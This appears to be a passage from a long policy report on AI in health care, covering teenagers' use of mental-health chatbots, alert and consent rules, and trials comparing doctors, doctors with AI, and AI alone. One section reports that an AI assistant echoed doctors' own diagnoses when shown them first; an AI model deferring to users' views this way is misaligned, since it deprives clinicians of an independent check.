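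At 7%, it makes sense to ask a teenager how she is and offer her a direct line to a counsellor, because a mistake would only irritate her briefly. But that figure is far too low to justify messaging parents without review. A company could ask teenagers in advance which adult to contact if reviewers confirm a case, and let them name an aunt or a school counsellor if they can't safely name a parent. Under SB 1119, it could do this alongside the crisis line. OpenAI already lets adults choose a trusted contact, and a 16-year-old who is afraid of her father needs that choice more than most adults do.

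## What young people want from these tools and their part in shaping them

Leah may not have told anyone that she talks to an app about her feelings. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. According to KSL's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI for mental health*, 19.2% had used an AI chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those users had told nobody. So about one in eight had sought this advice without telling anyone, although some may have thought that, like an internet search, it was not worth mentioning. Rules on alerts and parental controls will probably affect this group most, and it is also the hardest to consult.

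### How many young people use chatbots this way

An earlier survey by McBain's group had put the figure at 13.1%. It covered 1,058 people in February and March 2025, according to Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots*. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a six-point rise between samples of this size. For the earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (McBain, 2025) defined mental health advice as "advice or help when feeling sad, angry, or nervous", which covers an ordinary bad day as well as an illness.

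Figures from other surveys range from 3% to about 60%. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports the lowest. The highest comes from a survey by the JED Foundation, a US mental health group, reported in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026). The figures in HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) and the Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* fall in between.

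| Source | Country | Respondents | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | US | 1,009 people aged 12–21 | Mental health advice | 19.2% |
| HealthDay | US | 1,500 people aged 18–24 | Mental health support, at least once | 34% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | England and Wales | Nearly 11,000 people aged 13–17 | Mental health support in the past year | 25% |
| Sandle | England | Adolescents | Mental health support | Nearly 3% |
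| Chatterjee | US | More than 5,000 pupils aged 9–17 | Turning to a chatbot when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | About 58% |

Differences in the surveys' wording probably explain much of the spread. In KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas says he was so scared of a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. The JED survey would count him, but he might not describe what he did as getting mental health support. The two British figures are harder to reconcile because one is eight times the other, even though they cover similar ages. For American teenagers, the safest figure to use is about one in five, because it comes from a representative sample.

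KSL also reports that 91.7% of users in McBain and colleagues' survey found the advice somewhat or very helpful, but advice can feel helpful without doing much good. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told Chatterjee that her team is finding that middle schoolers who use chatbots for companionship grow lonelier over time. She theorizes that chatbots solve problems in the moment but erode people's ability to handle everyday stress. Her data are preliminary. The JED survey also linked some uses to worse mental health, but it can't show whether the use or the worse mental health came first.

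### Whether they want a person

Health professionals at ung.no, a free Norwegian government service, answer anonymous questions from people aged 13 to 20. For *AI aversion?*, Brandtzaeg and Skjuve (2026) also put 36 of these questions, all about mental health, to ChatGPT. In June 2024, they showed 440 people aged 17 to 21 two questions each, with one answer from a professional and one from ChatGPT. About half knew who had written each answer. All participants then said which answers they would recommend.

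| Recommended | Author hidden | Author shown |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers | 39% | 24% |
| Both | 34% | 31% |
| The professionals' answers | 27% | 46% |

When they didn't know the author, participants also rated ChatGPT's answers as clearer, more relevant, more useful and better at making the person feel seen and heard. When they did know, they rated the professionals higher on making the person feel seen and heard, and the two about equally on everything else.

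Brandtzaeg and Skjuve call this AI aversion, though they allow that it may be a preference for humans. Either way, it needn't be prejudice. A 17-year-old can't easily check whether advice about panic attacks is correct, so a professional's name is a sensible reason to trust it. She may also value having a person read her question. Telling young people that a chatbot wrote an answer therefore gives them information they use, even if it makes them less likely to recommend a good answer.

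The experiment also excluded questions about suicide, eating disorders and sexual abuse, and it used ChatGPT answers from May 2023. Participants saw both answers at once, but ung.no's professionals take one to five days to reply, so someone panicking on a Saturday night might settle for the chatbot.

Other young people's willingness to use these tools depends on how serious the problem is. eMHIC's *Developing Responsible AI for the Mental Health of Young People*, an account by the researcher Caroline Figueroa, describes six Dutch workshops with people aged 12 to 25. Participants saw chatbots as useful for finding information, activities or new skills, but clearly preferred real people for serious problems. They also worried that lonely users would become dependent on chatbots. A Nuffield Foundation think piece, which draws on work with people aged 14 to 24 in the UK, reports that many firmly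 intended to reject generative AI for ethical, environmental or privacy reasons.

Young people who would rather talk to a person may not have one available. In the survey HealthDay reports, people who had used a chatbot for support in the past month were more likely than others to have also asked friends or family for advice, but no more likely to have seen a professional, perhaps partly because of cost.

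### Control over data and alerts

The most detailed answer on confidentiality comes from an Australian study of Mia, a chatbot that University of Sydney researchers first designed for professionals in youth mental health services. *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues, 2026) reports on online workshops in which 32 people discussed how to adapt Mia for young users. The 19 who gave their age were between 18 and 30, so apparently few participants, if any, were minors.

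Participants wanted to see Mia's evidence and reasoning, and one said it would be annoying to discover that clinicians had a fuller view of the same information. They wanted Mia to act as a guide and thought acting as a friend would be inappropriate. On privacy, they distinguished between what a user types and what the AI infers. Users would control the raw conversation and decide who could see it, while clinicians would see the AI's summaries, recommendations and any warning that the user was at risk.

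This is a sensible compromise, but it can still reveal what a user wants to keep secret. Under this rule, Leah's counsellor wouldn't read her messages but would receive the 12% score, which may be the one thing Leah wanted to keep from her. The workshops also concerned people already in contact with a service. An adult client who lets her own clinician see a warning is in a different position from a 16-year-old whose app might warn her mother.

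Young people are also uneasy about AI making inferences about them. *The Acceptability of AI-Driven Resource Signposting to Young People* (Cliffe, Biddle and colleagues, 2025) cites a German study in which only 19% of participants felt negative about AI in mental health apps, but participants disliked it using their personal thoughts, feelings or diagnoses. Cliffe and colleagues interviewed 12 users of Tellmi, a British peer support app, aged 16 to 23. All 12 liked the idea of AI suggesting articles and services related to a post. Most wanted to know what the AI was for, what happened to their data and who controlled it. One was reassured that the feature didn't seem designed to keep people on the app longer.

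### Where self-care ends

Petersson, Ahlborg and Häggström Westberg, in *I Believe That AI Will Recognize the Problem Before It Happens*, interviewed 25 people aged 20 to 30 who had sought help from a student health centre in southern Sweden. The interviews ran from December 2021 to January 2023, so most participants had probably never used a chatbot like ChatGPT. They hoped that AI would check in on them between appointments, guide them to the right service and give warning before they became seriously ill. They rarely explained how it would collect the information to do this, and many of their worries were about such collection. One participant feared that being told to expect anxiety in five months would cause it.

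They also thought that professionals should keep ultimate responsibility for care decisions. That doesn't settle what a professional is responsible for when software monitors someone all week. Petersson and colleagues ask future researchers to define where the health service's responsibility for collecting information ends and a person's responsibility for self-care begins.

Suppose a clinic prescribes a monitoring app to a student, and the app detects that he has slept three hours a night for a week. If only he sees the pattern, acting on it is self-care. But when the clinic also receives the data, he may assume somebody is checking it and not call. If nobody is, he could be worse off than if the clinic had collected nothing. The clinic should tell him who reads the data and how quickly, as well as asking for his consent to share it.

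### A say in care and a say in design

Most of these wishes concern young people's own care, such as choosing who reads a conversation, how much detail a chatbot gives and when a person takes over. Young people may also want a say in how companies build the tools, but the evidence for this separate wish is weaker. Figueroa's participants agreed that developers must include young people in the design process, but people who attend a design workshop are more likely than most to think so. Leah might care a great deal about who gets her alerts but have no interest in joining an advisory panel.

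Young people can have a say in designing an app without each having a say in how it treats them, and vice versa. A panel of teenagers could vote for alerts that always go to a parent, and Leah would have no more choice than if the company's engineers had made the rule. An app could also let her name her own contact even if no young person had helped to design it.

Two models set out what participation in design should involve. Laura Lundy's model builds on the right to be heard in Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and has four parts. If Leah's app company wanted pupils' views on its alerts, it would have to provide:

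- Space: an opportunity to give their views safely, for instance in a session without parents or teachers.
- Voice: help in forming and expressing those views, such as a plain explanation of how often an alert would be wrong.
- Audience: a listener with the power to act, which here means whoever sets the threshold.
- Influence: proper weight for what they say, so that the company changes the rule or tells them why it hasn't.

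Roger Hart's ladder of participation ranks projects by how much power young people have. On the lowest three of its eight rungs (manipulation, decoration and tokenism), they take part only for show. Higher up, adults inform and consult them, then share decisions with them, and at the top young people start projects themselves. The ladder is useful for identifying sham participation, but the highest rung isn't always the best. Poulsen and colleagues' participants accepted that clinical standards, and not users' preferences alone, should govern how a chatbot detects risk. Lundy's model suits such decisions better because its test is whether young people's views were given weight, even if somebody else decided.

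### When researchers involve young people

Blease, Tibbs and colleagues argue in *Coproduction Without Youth?* that research on digital mental health often fails to give young people influence. Researchers may invite them to suggest ideas at the start or test a nearly finished product, but leave them out of decisions about which problem to solve, how to introduce the tool and how to judge whether it works. For example, a team may decide that its app will alert parents and then ask teenagers what colour the alert screen should be.

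Blease and colleagues draw on earlier reviews and their own consultations, and don't count how often young people are left out. Besides indifference, they blame ethics committees' worries about research with minors, grants that rarely include enough money to involve young people, and funders who want quick results. Studies also often require a parent's permission, which can exclude young people who are seeking help in confidence. Excluding them leaves a serious gap, because most people who use chatbots for mental health advice have told nobody they do so.

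They propose a set of minimum expectations:

1. Researchers state which model of participation they use, why, and how much influence young people will have.
2. They record who took part at each stage, and don't call a project co-design if young people only offered early ideas or tested the product.
3. They report which decisions young people influenced and what changed as a result.
4. Funders require a budget for participation.
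5. Ethics committees ask researchers to justify leaving young people out, and match safeguards to the level of involvement.
6. Young people help to govern commercial AI through bodies such as advisory panels and citizens' assemblies, alongside independent scrutiny of the systems.
7. Journals and funders demand clear reports of all this.

The third item on the list would do most to expose tokenism, because a team that can't name a decision that changed would have to admit it. But most of the list applies to researchers, while most young people use products from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Blease and colleagues think young people have little or no influence over those products.

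### Whether participation gives young people power

A panel can miss the people a decision affects most. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of an app's users would be in danger if it alerted their parents. A randomly chosen panel of 12 would have a 54% chance of including none. Real panels aren't random, and one that required a parent's permission would probably miss these users more often. Cliffe and colleagues recruited through a notification in Tellmi, so they reached only people who already used the app. They also had to turn away three volunteers for being too young, although Tellmi accepts users from age 11.

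Participation can still change a tool. In Poulsen and colleagues' study, participants first tried the version of Mia made for professionals and asked for an introduction explaining what Mia does, how it reasons and how it handles data. The team revised the interface in response to their feedback and used the new version in later testing. Figueroa's team also built a first prototype from its workshops, but she doesn't specify which features came from the young people.

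The Mia case is evidence that young people influenced a prototype, but the researchers had invited them to do so. We can learn little from it about what happens when young people want something that would cost a company money, such as shorter sessions or less stored data. OpenAI kept working on its erotic mode after all eight of its expert advisers had warned against it, and teenagers on a panel would have even less standing to object.

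Young people would have more power if someone had to act on their advice. A school buying Leah's app could refuse to sign until a group of pupils had approved the alert rule, or a regulator could require companies to publish such a group's objections and answer them. The group should still decide only the default and the range of choices, and leave the final choice to each user, because Leah knows better than any panel which adult she could bear to hear from at one in the morning.

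## Whether people and AI decide better together than apart

Colorado's law requires a therapist to approve the treatment plans that AI drafts, while Utah's pilots aim to remove the need for a doctor to approve each prescription. Which approach is safer depends partly on whether the people who check AI's decisions correct more errors than they introduce. If they introduce more than they correct, requiring their approval delays care and makes it less accurate.

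### Counting corrections and new mistakes

Suppose an AI system handles 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer checks all 100. She corrects 4 of the 10 errors but overturns 6 of the 90 correct answers, leaving 12 errors instead of 10.

She isn't a careless reviewer, since she leaves more than 93% of the correct answers alone. But correct answers outnumber errors nine to one, so even a low rate of wrongly overturning them can cancel out the errors she catches. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that she catches, and v the share of its correct answers that she overturns. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

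c × e > v × (1 − e)

Here c is 40% and v is about 6.7%, so she helps only if the system is wrong more than about one time in seven. If the system made 20 errors, she would catch 8 and introduce about 5. If it made only 2, she would catch about 1 and introduce 6 or 7. A reviewer who improves care this year could therefore make it worse once the company releases a better model.

This count treats all errors as equally bad. If the four she catches are missed heart attacks and the six she introduces are unnecessary blood tests, the 12 errors with her review are much less harmful than the 10 without it. In this example, review is worthwhile if the errors she catches are on average more than 1.5 times as bad as those she introduces.

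The results also change if she sees only the cases the system marks as uncertain. Suppose it marks 20, which include 8 of its 10 errors. Even if she reviews no better than before, she will catch about 3 errors and introduce about 1, leaving about 8 in total. She also has five times as long for each case. But the 2 errors the system did not mark reach patients unreviewed. If the system marked cases no better than chance, the 20 would include only about 2 errors, and her review would not reduce the total.

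Utah's concordance figures can't show whether review helps, because they don't show who was right. To test this, researchers need cases with a known answer, and most of their trials use written cases.

### Trials with doctors

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing those of CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse.

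The paper's counts imply that CORA alone was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors avoided 31 of those errors but gave wrong answers in 67 cases where CORA was right, so they made 128 errors in total. In 61 of those 67 cases, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and didn't switch to the right one. CORA made the doctors more accurate, but accepting its answer every time would have been more accurate still, at 87.5%. At least for exam questions, this result favors delegation over requiring approval. Exam questions suit software unusually well because somebody has already collected the relevant facts and there is no patient to ask.

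*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used harder material, basing 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Its tests of AI systems ran into 2026. In a randomised study, 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Software then scored the plans against specialists' ratings of thousands of possible actions.

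The doctors wrote better plans with AI, but those plans still scored below many AI systems working alone. Some doctors barely used it. Those who used it averaged 1.8 exchanges and often left out its good suggestions. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's answers. This is some of the best evidence that people and AI could do better together than apart.

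The scoring may exaggerate the doctors' failure because it penalises omissions. A doctor who thinks a patient will follow three instructions but not nine may leave six out on purpose. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring software was strict about omissions, many of which concerned counselling and follow-up. The AI systems were not safe by themselves. Following their advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

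In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), teams of doctors and AI came closer to the AI's own score. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs and criticised both. Some saw the AI's view before giving their own, while others gave theirs first. Both groups scored higher than doctors without AI, and the difference between their scores and the AI's alone was small enough to be due to chance. This supports the case for clinicians keeping the final say, since with a well-designed tool they seem to lose little accuracy compared with leaving the decision to the AI.

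The trial also complicates the advice that doctors should record their own view first. Doctors who saw the AI's view first scored about 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, although the overall scores were similar. When doctors went first, the AI seemed to copy them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them, compared with 3% if it hadn't. A second opinion adds little if it repeats the first, so if Ruth's dermatologist wants an independent check on the mole, she should give the program the photograph without telling it her own opinion.

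A 2024 study by Goh and colleagues started much of this research. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that they gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to the doctors' scores, yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
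|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% (implied by the counts) |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if the doctor did | 87% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | About 90% |

The trials scored doctors in different ways, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The evidence that AI can improve doctors' written answers has become much clearer since 2024. Better models may explain some of this, but Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial, and their AI alone scored about the same. They attribute the improvement to how they organised the work. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of the trials. Another trial by Goh's group, in 2025, fits this pattern. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), GPT-4 improved doctors' scores on patient-care tasks, but the doctors using it took longer and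 didn't automatically outperform it.

*AI Consilium* also describes a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, in which doctors using language models did better on average than doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis. However, the size of the benefit varied a lot, and there was a substantial risk that unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

### When the advice is wrong

A person reviewing an AI's advice is most useful when the advice is wrong, but real errors may be too rare to study in a small trial. Some researchers therefore plant errors in the advice and see who catches them.

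*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, tested a way to direct doctors' attention. The 72 doctors, all trained in using AI, could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with serious errors planted in three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of how far to trust each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

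This is encouraging for selective review, in which a person looks mainly at doubtful cases. Wu and colleagues point out that models can't reliably signal their own uncertainty, but the traffic light used the average rating from three different language models instead of relying on ChatGPT to assess itself. Still, the doctors saw two kinds of warning together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The errors were also deliberate, and the other models may be worse at detecting mistakes they would make themselves.

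An earlier trial suggests that, without a warning, such errors can lower doctors' scores even when the doctors are trained to evaluate AI output and free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations scored 84.9%, while those whose recommendations contained errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Nobody had to use the AI, but about 70% of doctors in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

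*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest figures on catching errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
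|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms for which the AI gave a wrong suggestion. This weakens the case for requiring a clinician's approval, because the clinician misses many of the errors that approval is meant to catch. If a law requires approval anyway, the finding supports assigning it to experienced staff.

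None of these experiments gives the error rate to expect in a clinic. Researchers made between 30% and 50% of the suggestions wrong, and a hospital would soon stop using a tool that was wrong that often. But lower error rates might make doctors less alert, because a doctor who has approved 200 good recommendations in a row may hardly read the next one.

Showing doctors the reasons behind AI advice has helped less than one might hope. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In the dermatology trial, citations both helped and harmed. When CORA was right, doctors who had been wrong switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, compared with 34% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their answer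 34.8% of the time if they thought a citation supported CORA, compared with 92% if they didn't.

The last two percentages come from only 48 decisions. The doctors also judged the citations themselves, so some may have thought a source supportive because CORA had already persuaded them. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that clinicians can review AI safely as long as it shows its sources.

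Clinicians may not notice that AI has misled them. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 crossover study in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made while using AI were associated with its misleading effect, yet in interviews all the clinicians denied that it had misled them. A hospital therefore can't find out whether its reviewers are working well by asking them.

Janhonen and colleagues nevertheless want a person involved at every stage of a clinical decision. Their best example is software that classes a patient as ready to go home with physical therapy but has no record that she can't manage stairs and lives in a building without a lift. A nurse who talked to her would find this out. The example is a good reason to have somebody speak to the patient, but it doesn't show that a busy doctor reading the software's recommendation would correct it. AHRQ, the US government's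 agency for research on health care quality, similarly warns that human review assumes people are effective and consistent reviewers, which "does not always hold true".

There is some evidence against automation bias, or excessive deference to AI, in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers compared doctors' notes with and without PreA and found no sign that doctors were copying its assessments. However, the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored PreA altogether.

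### The Penda Health trial in Kenya

Improvements in written answers matter only if they lead to better care, and only studies with patients can test that. The largest tests come from Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic chain that uses the AI Consult warning tool.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians who did or did not have the tool. In the first results, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*.

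Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then studied patient outcomes in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without AI Consult. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

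Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but chance could explain this. The plausible effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

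Meanwhile, the clinicians' records improved. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Several explanations could reconcile this with the main result. Failures were rare even without AI, so there was little room for improvement, and two weeks may be too short for the benefits of a better plan to appear. Some patients also get better after a poor plan or can't afford to follow a good one, so a company that reports only better plans hasn't shown that patients are healthier.

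The trial also provides unusual evidence about clinicians' judgement. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult gave its most serious kind of warning. They rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in about 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in about 4%. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and didn't follow it in 232. The experts thought the clinicians' decisions were justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases.

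These clinicians seem to have relied on the AI too little, whereas the radiologists in the mammogram experiment relied on it too much. This weakens the case for giving clinicians the final say, though the experts weren't present at the consultations and may have missed good reasons for ignoring a warning. The trial supports using AI as a safety net, but it offers little support for delegating decisions to AI, because a clinician made the decision in every case. The tool's language model cost about four cents per patient, and reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool.

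A safety net can also greatly help a few people without changing the average. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits the tool with helping her notice an infant's heart murmur that she thinks she would have missed on any other day (Michigan Public, 2026). A specialist confirmed a heart defect. According to Agweyu and colleagues, a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

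Unlike most of these studies, the trial included many minors, who made up 38% of the patients analysed. The tool's effect showed no sign of varying with age. But about three in five of the minors were under five, and most patients of all ages had fevers or infections. The trial therefore provides some evidence about using AI in the care of sick young children, but almost none about using it when a 16-year-old discusses self-harm.

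### Loss of skill

The clinicians in all these studies learned most of their skills without AI. Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on AI for years could erode those skills. They cite a 2025 observational study at several centres, by Budzyń and colleagues, on the risk that doctors who perform colonoscopies become less skilled after exposure to AI. Without random assignment, it is harder to rule out other explanations for a decline, such as busier clinics or a different mix of patients.

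In the opening example, the reviewer caught 4 of the system's 10 errors. If years of approving its answers meant she caught only 2, the total would rise from 12 errors to 14. Patients would also be worse off on any day when the software failed and she had to work alone.

Experience partly protected the radiologists from bad suggestions, although Janhonen and colleagues think experts are no less prone to complacency than amateurs. If experience does help, trainees may be most at risk, and they could become senior reviewers without ever learning to do the work themselves. Clinics could reduce this risk by having staff handle some cases without AI and checking whether their accuracy falls from year to year.

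Loss of skill weakens the argument for routine approval, which relies on alert reviewers. It also weakens the argument for delegation, because Utah's systems pass their hardest cases to doctors, and doctors who no longer see the easy cases may get less practice at recognising hard ones.

### The public with a chatbot

Members of the public have no medical training and must also work out which facts to tell an AI. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a British trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, shows how much this matters. Nearly 1,300 adults chose what to do in medical scenarios, and the researchers tracked where the models' knowledge failed to reach participants' decisions.

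| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full written scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talking with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because people left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The rest occurred because people didn't use the model's suggestions. That is understandable, since the models gave an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation and only about a third of these were correct. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

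People without a chatbot, most of whom searched the internet or used what they already knew, had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with one. However, the participants were acting out invented illnesses, and someone with a real headache may describe it more fully.

The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but newer models seem to have part of the same problem. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on advising patients how urgently they needed care. The models still often failed to ask for missing information and prematurely advised that the problem wasn't urgent. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests start too late, after someone has turned a patient's worries into a clear case description. Doctors do this by taking a history, which is a large part of diagnosis. In a classic study the paper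 cites, the diagnosis made after the referral letter and history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

Researchers can test newer chatbots quickly and cheaply on patients simulated by software. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models this way and found that their accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patients had biased ideas about their own illness. But when Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with simulated users, the models scored better than they had with real people, and the results only weakly predicted how the real people did. Companies will therefore have to test a chatbot with real people to know whether it helps the public.

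These findings weaken the claim that a chatbot gives an adult what she needs to decide without a clinician, but not her right to decide, which never depended on her choosing well. They strengthen the case for involving clinicians, who know what to ask. Developers could also use their influence over design to help, for example by making the chatbot ask about a stiff neck before it says anything about stress. All the participants were over 18, so applying the results to teenagers would be a guess.

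### Therapy chatbots and their supervisors

Psychotherapy usually has no single correct answer for a reviewer to check, but researchers can ask people about their symptoms before and after treatment. The early studies cited in California's debate over SB 903 found some benefit, mostly for people with milder problems. This strengthens the case for offering therapy chatbots to adults who would otherwise get no treatment. How much it strengthens the case for unsupervised use depends on who supervised the people in those studies.

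Suppose 200 adults with depression use a chatbot for a month, and trained staff read every conversation. Three people write about suicide, and staff phone each of them the same day. At the end, the average participant feels better and nobody has come to harm. The result would be good evidence for a chatbot with staff on call. A company that sold the same software without the staff would be offering a different treatment, and the trial couldn't show what would have happened to those three people without a phone call.

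It would be wrong to withhold help from people in danger to test whether reviewing only flagged conversations is safe. Researchers could instead have one team respond only to conversations that the software flags, while a second team reads everything and steps in whenever the first misses someone in danger. The number of these interventions would measure the risk that remains when people rely on the flags. Selective review would be reasonable for similar adults if the second team rarely had to step in, but if it often did, somebody would need to keep reading everything.

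Even a good result would not settle whether Leah's app could do without a counsellor. Teenagers may describe distress differently from adults. A trial for her age group would also have to count both the teenagers whom staff reached and those who stopped sharing because staff were reading.

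## Who answers when an AI-informed decision causes harm

Trials can measure how many of an AI system's errors reviewers miss, but they can't determine who should answer for the ones that reach patients. Some philosophers worry that nobody will be to blame for these errors, while some doctors worry that they will take the blame for software they neither built nor understand.

### When nobody seems to be at fault

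Suppose Owen, the Utah patient who renews his blood pressure tablets through an AI system, tells the software that he feels "a bit wobbly" in the mornings. The software doesn't recognise this as dizziness and renews the drug. No doctor checks that renewal, and a week later Owen faints and breaks his hip.

People usually deserve blame only for what they controlled and could have foreseen. The engineers controlled the software but couldn't have predicted how it would interpret that phrase. The doctors who check a sample of renewals would have understood it but never saw it, and Owen answered honestly. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

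Sceptics reply that the engineers didn't need to foresee that particular phrase. They knew that software handling thousands of conversations would misread some answers, and the company released it anyway. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) makes a similar argument about opaque clinical systems, whose outputs it calls "foreseeably unforeseeable". Under its test, someone is responsible for a consequence if they acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. Companies sell medical software voluntarily and can foresee that it will sometimes be wrong.

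This reply works well if the company skipped a test that would have caught the mistake, but less well if it tested the software on dozens of descriptions of dizziness, found that it hardly ever missed one, and reasonably concluded that patients were better off with it. Blaming the company for Owen's hip would then be like blaming a careful drug manufacturer for a very rare side effect. So there are probably some harms for which nobody deserves blame, as there were in medicine long before AI. Even if Owen's injury is one of them, he still needs money and an explanation.

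Someone could also take on responsibility voluntarily. If a dog escapes through a gate that a delivery driver left open, the dog's owner may apologise and pay for the neighbour's ruined flower bed, even though the owner did nothing wrong. A company could promise, before it launches a system, to explain every serious error to the patient and pay for the harm. Owen would then get most of what he needs without anyone being wrongly blamed. But the companies with the worst products have the most reason to refuse. A hospital might also make a junior doctor sign off hundreds of outputs a day, then treat her signature as if she had freely accepted responsibility.

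### Blame that lands on the nearest person

A "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure and so protects the company that made it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The term comes from a 2019 paper by M. C. Elish, which Lawton and colleagues cite for the risk that the nearest human operator will bear most of the responsibility when a partly automated system goes wrong. As their own example, they write that in many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot driver-assistance system stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact. No driver can take over that quickly, but in Britain the driver would probably still be liable.

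Their term "liability sink" applies the same idea to a clinician's legal liability. Under National Health Service (NHS) guidance in England, a health professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. But a doctor using a diabetes program may not know that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. The program's developer has a commercial reason to describe its product as decision support, because regulators approve such products more quickly and cheaply than diagnostic ones.

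In early 2022, before chatbots became popular, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues interviewed 42 American psychiatrists and family doctors about hypothetical AI tools, including one that identified patients at risk of suicide. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the doctors were optimistic about AI in the long run but worried that it could mislead their judgement and expose them to lawsuits.

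Clinicians can suffer psychologically as well as financially. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in an incident that harms a patient can develop depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, and some die by suicide. Learning from the mistake often helps them recover, but learning from it is difficult if nobody can tell why the software was wrong.

### Why a patient in England would sue the doctor

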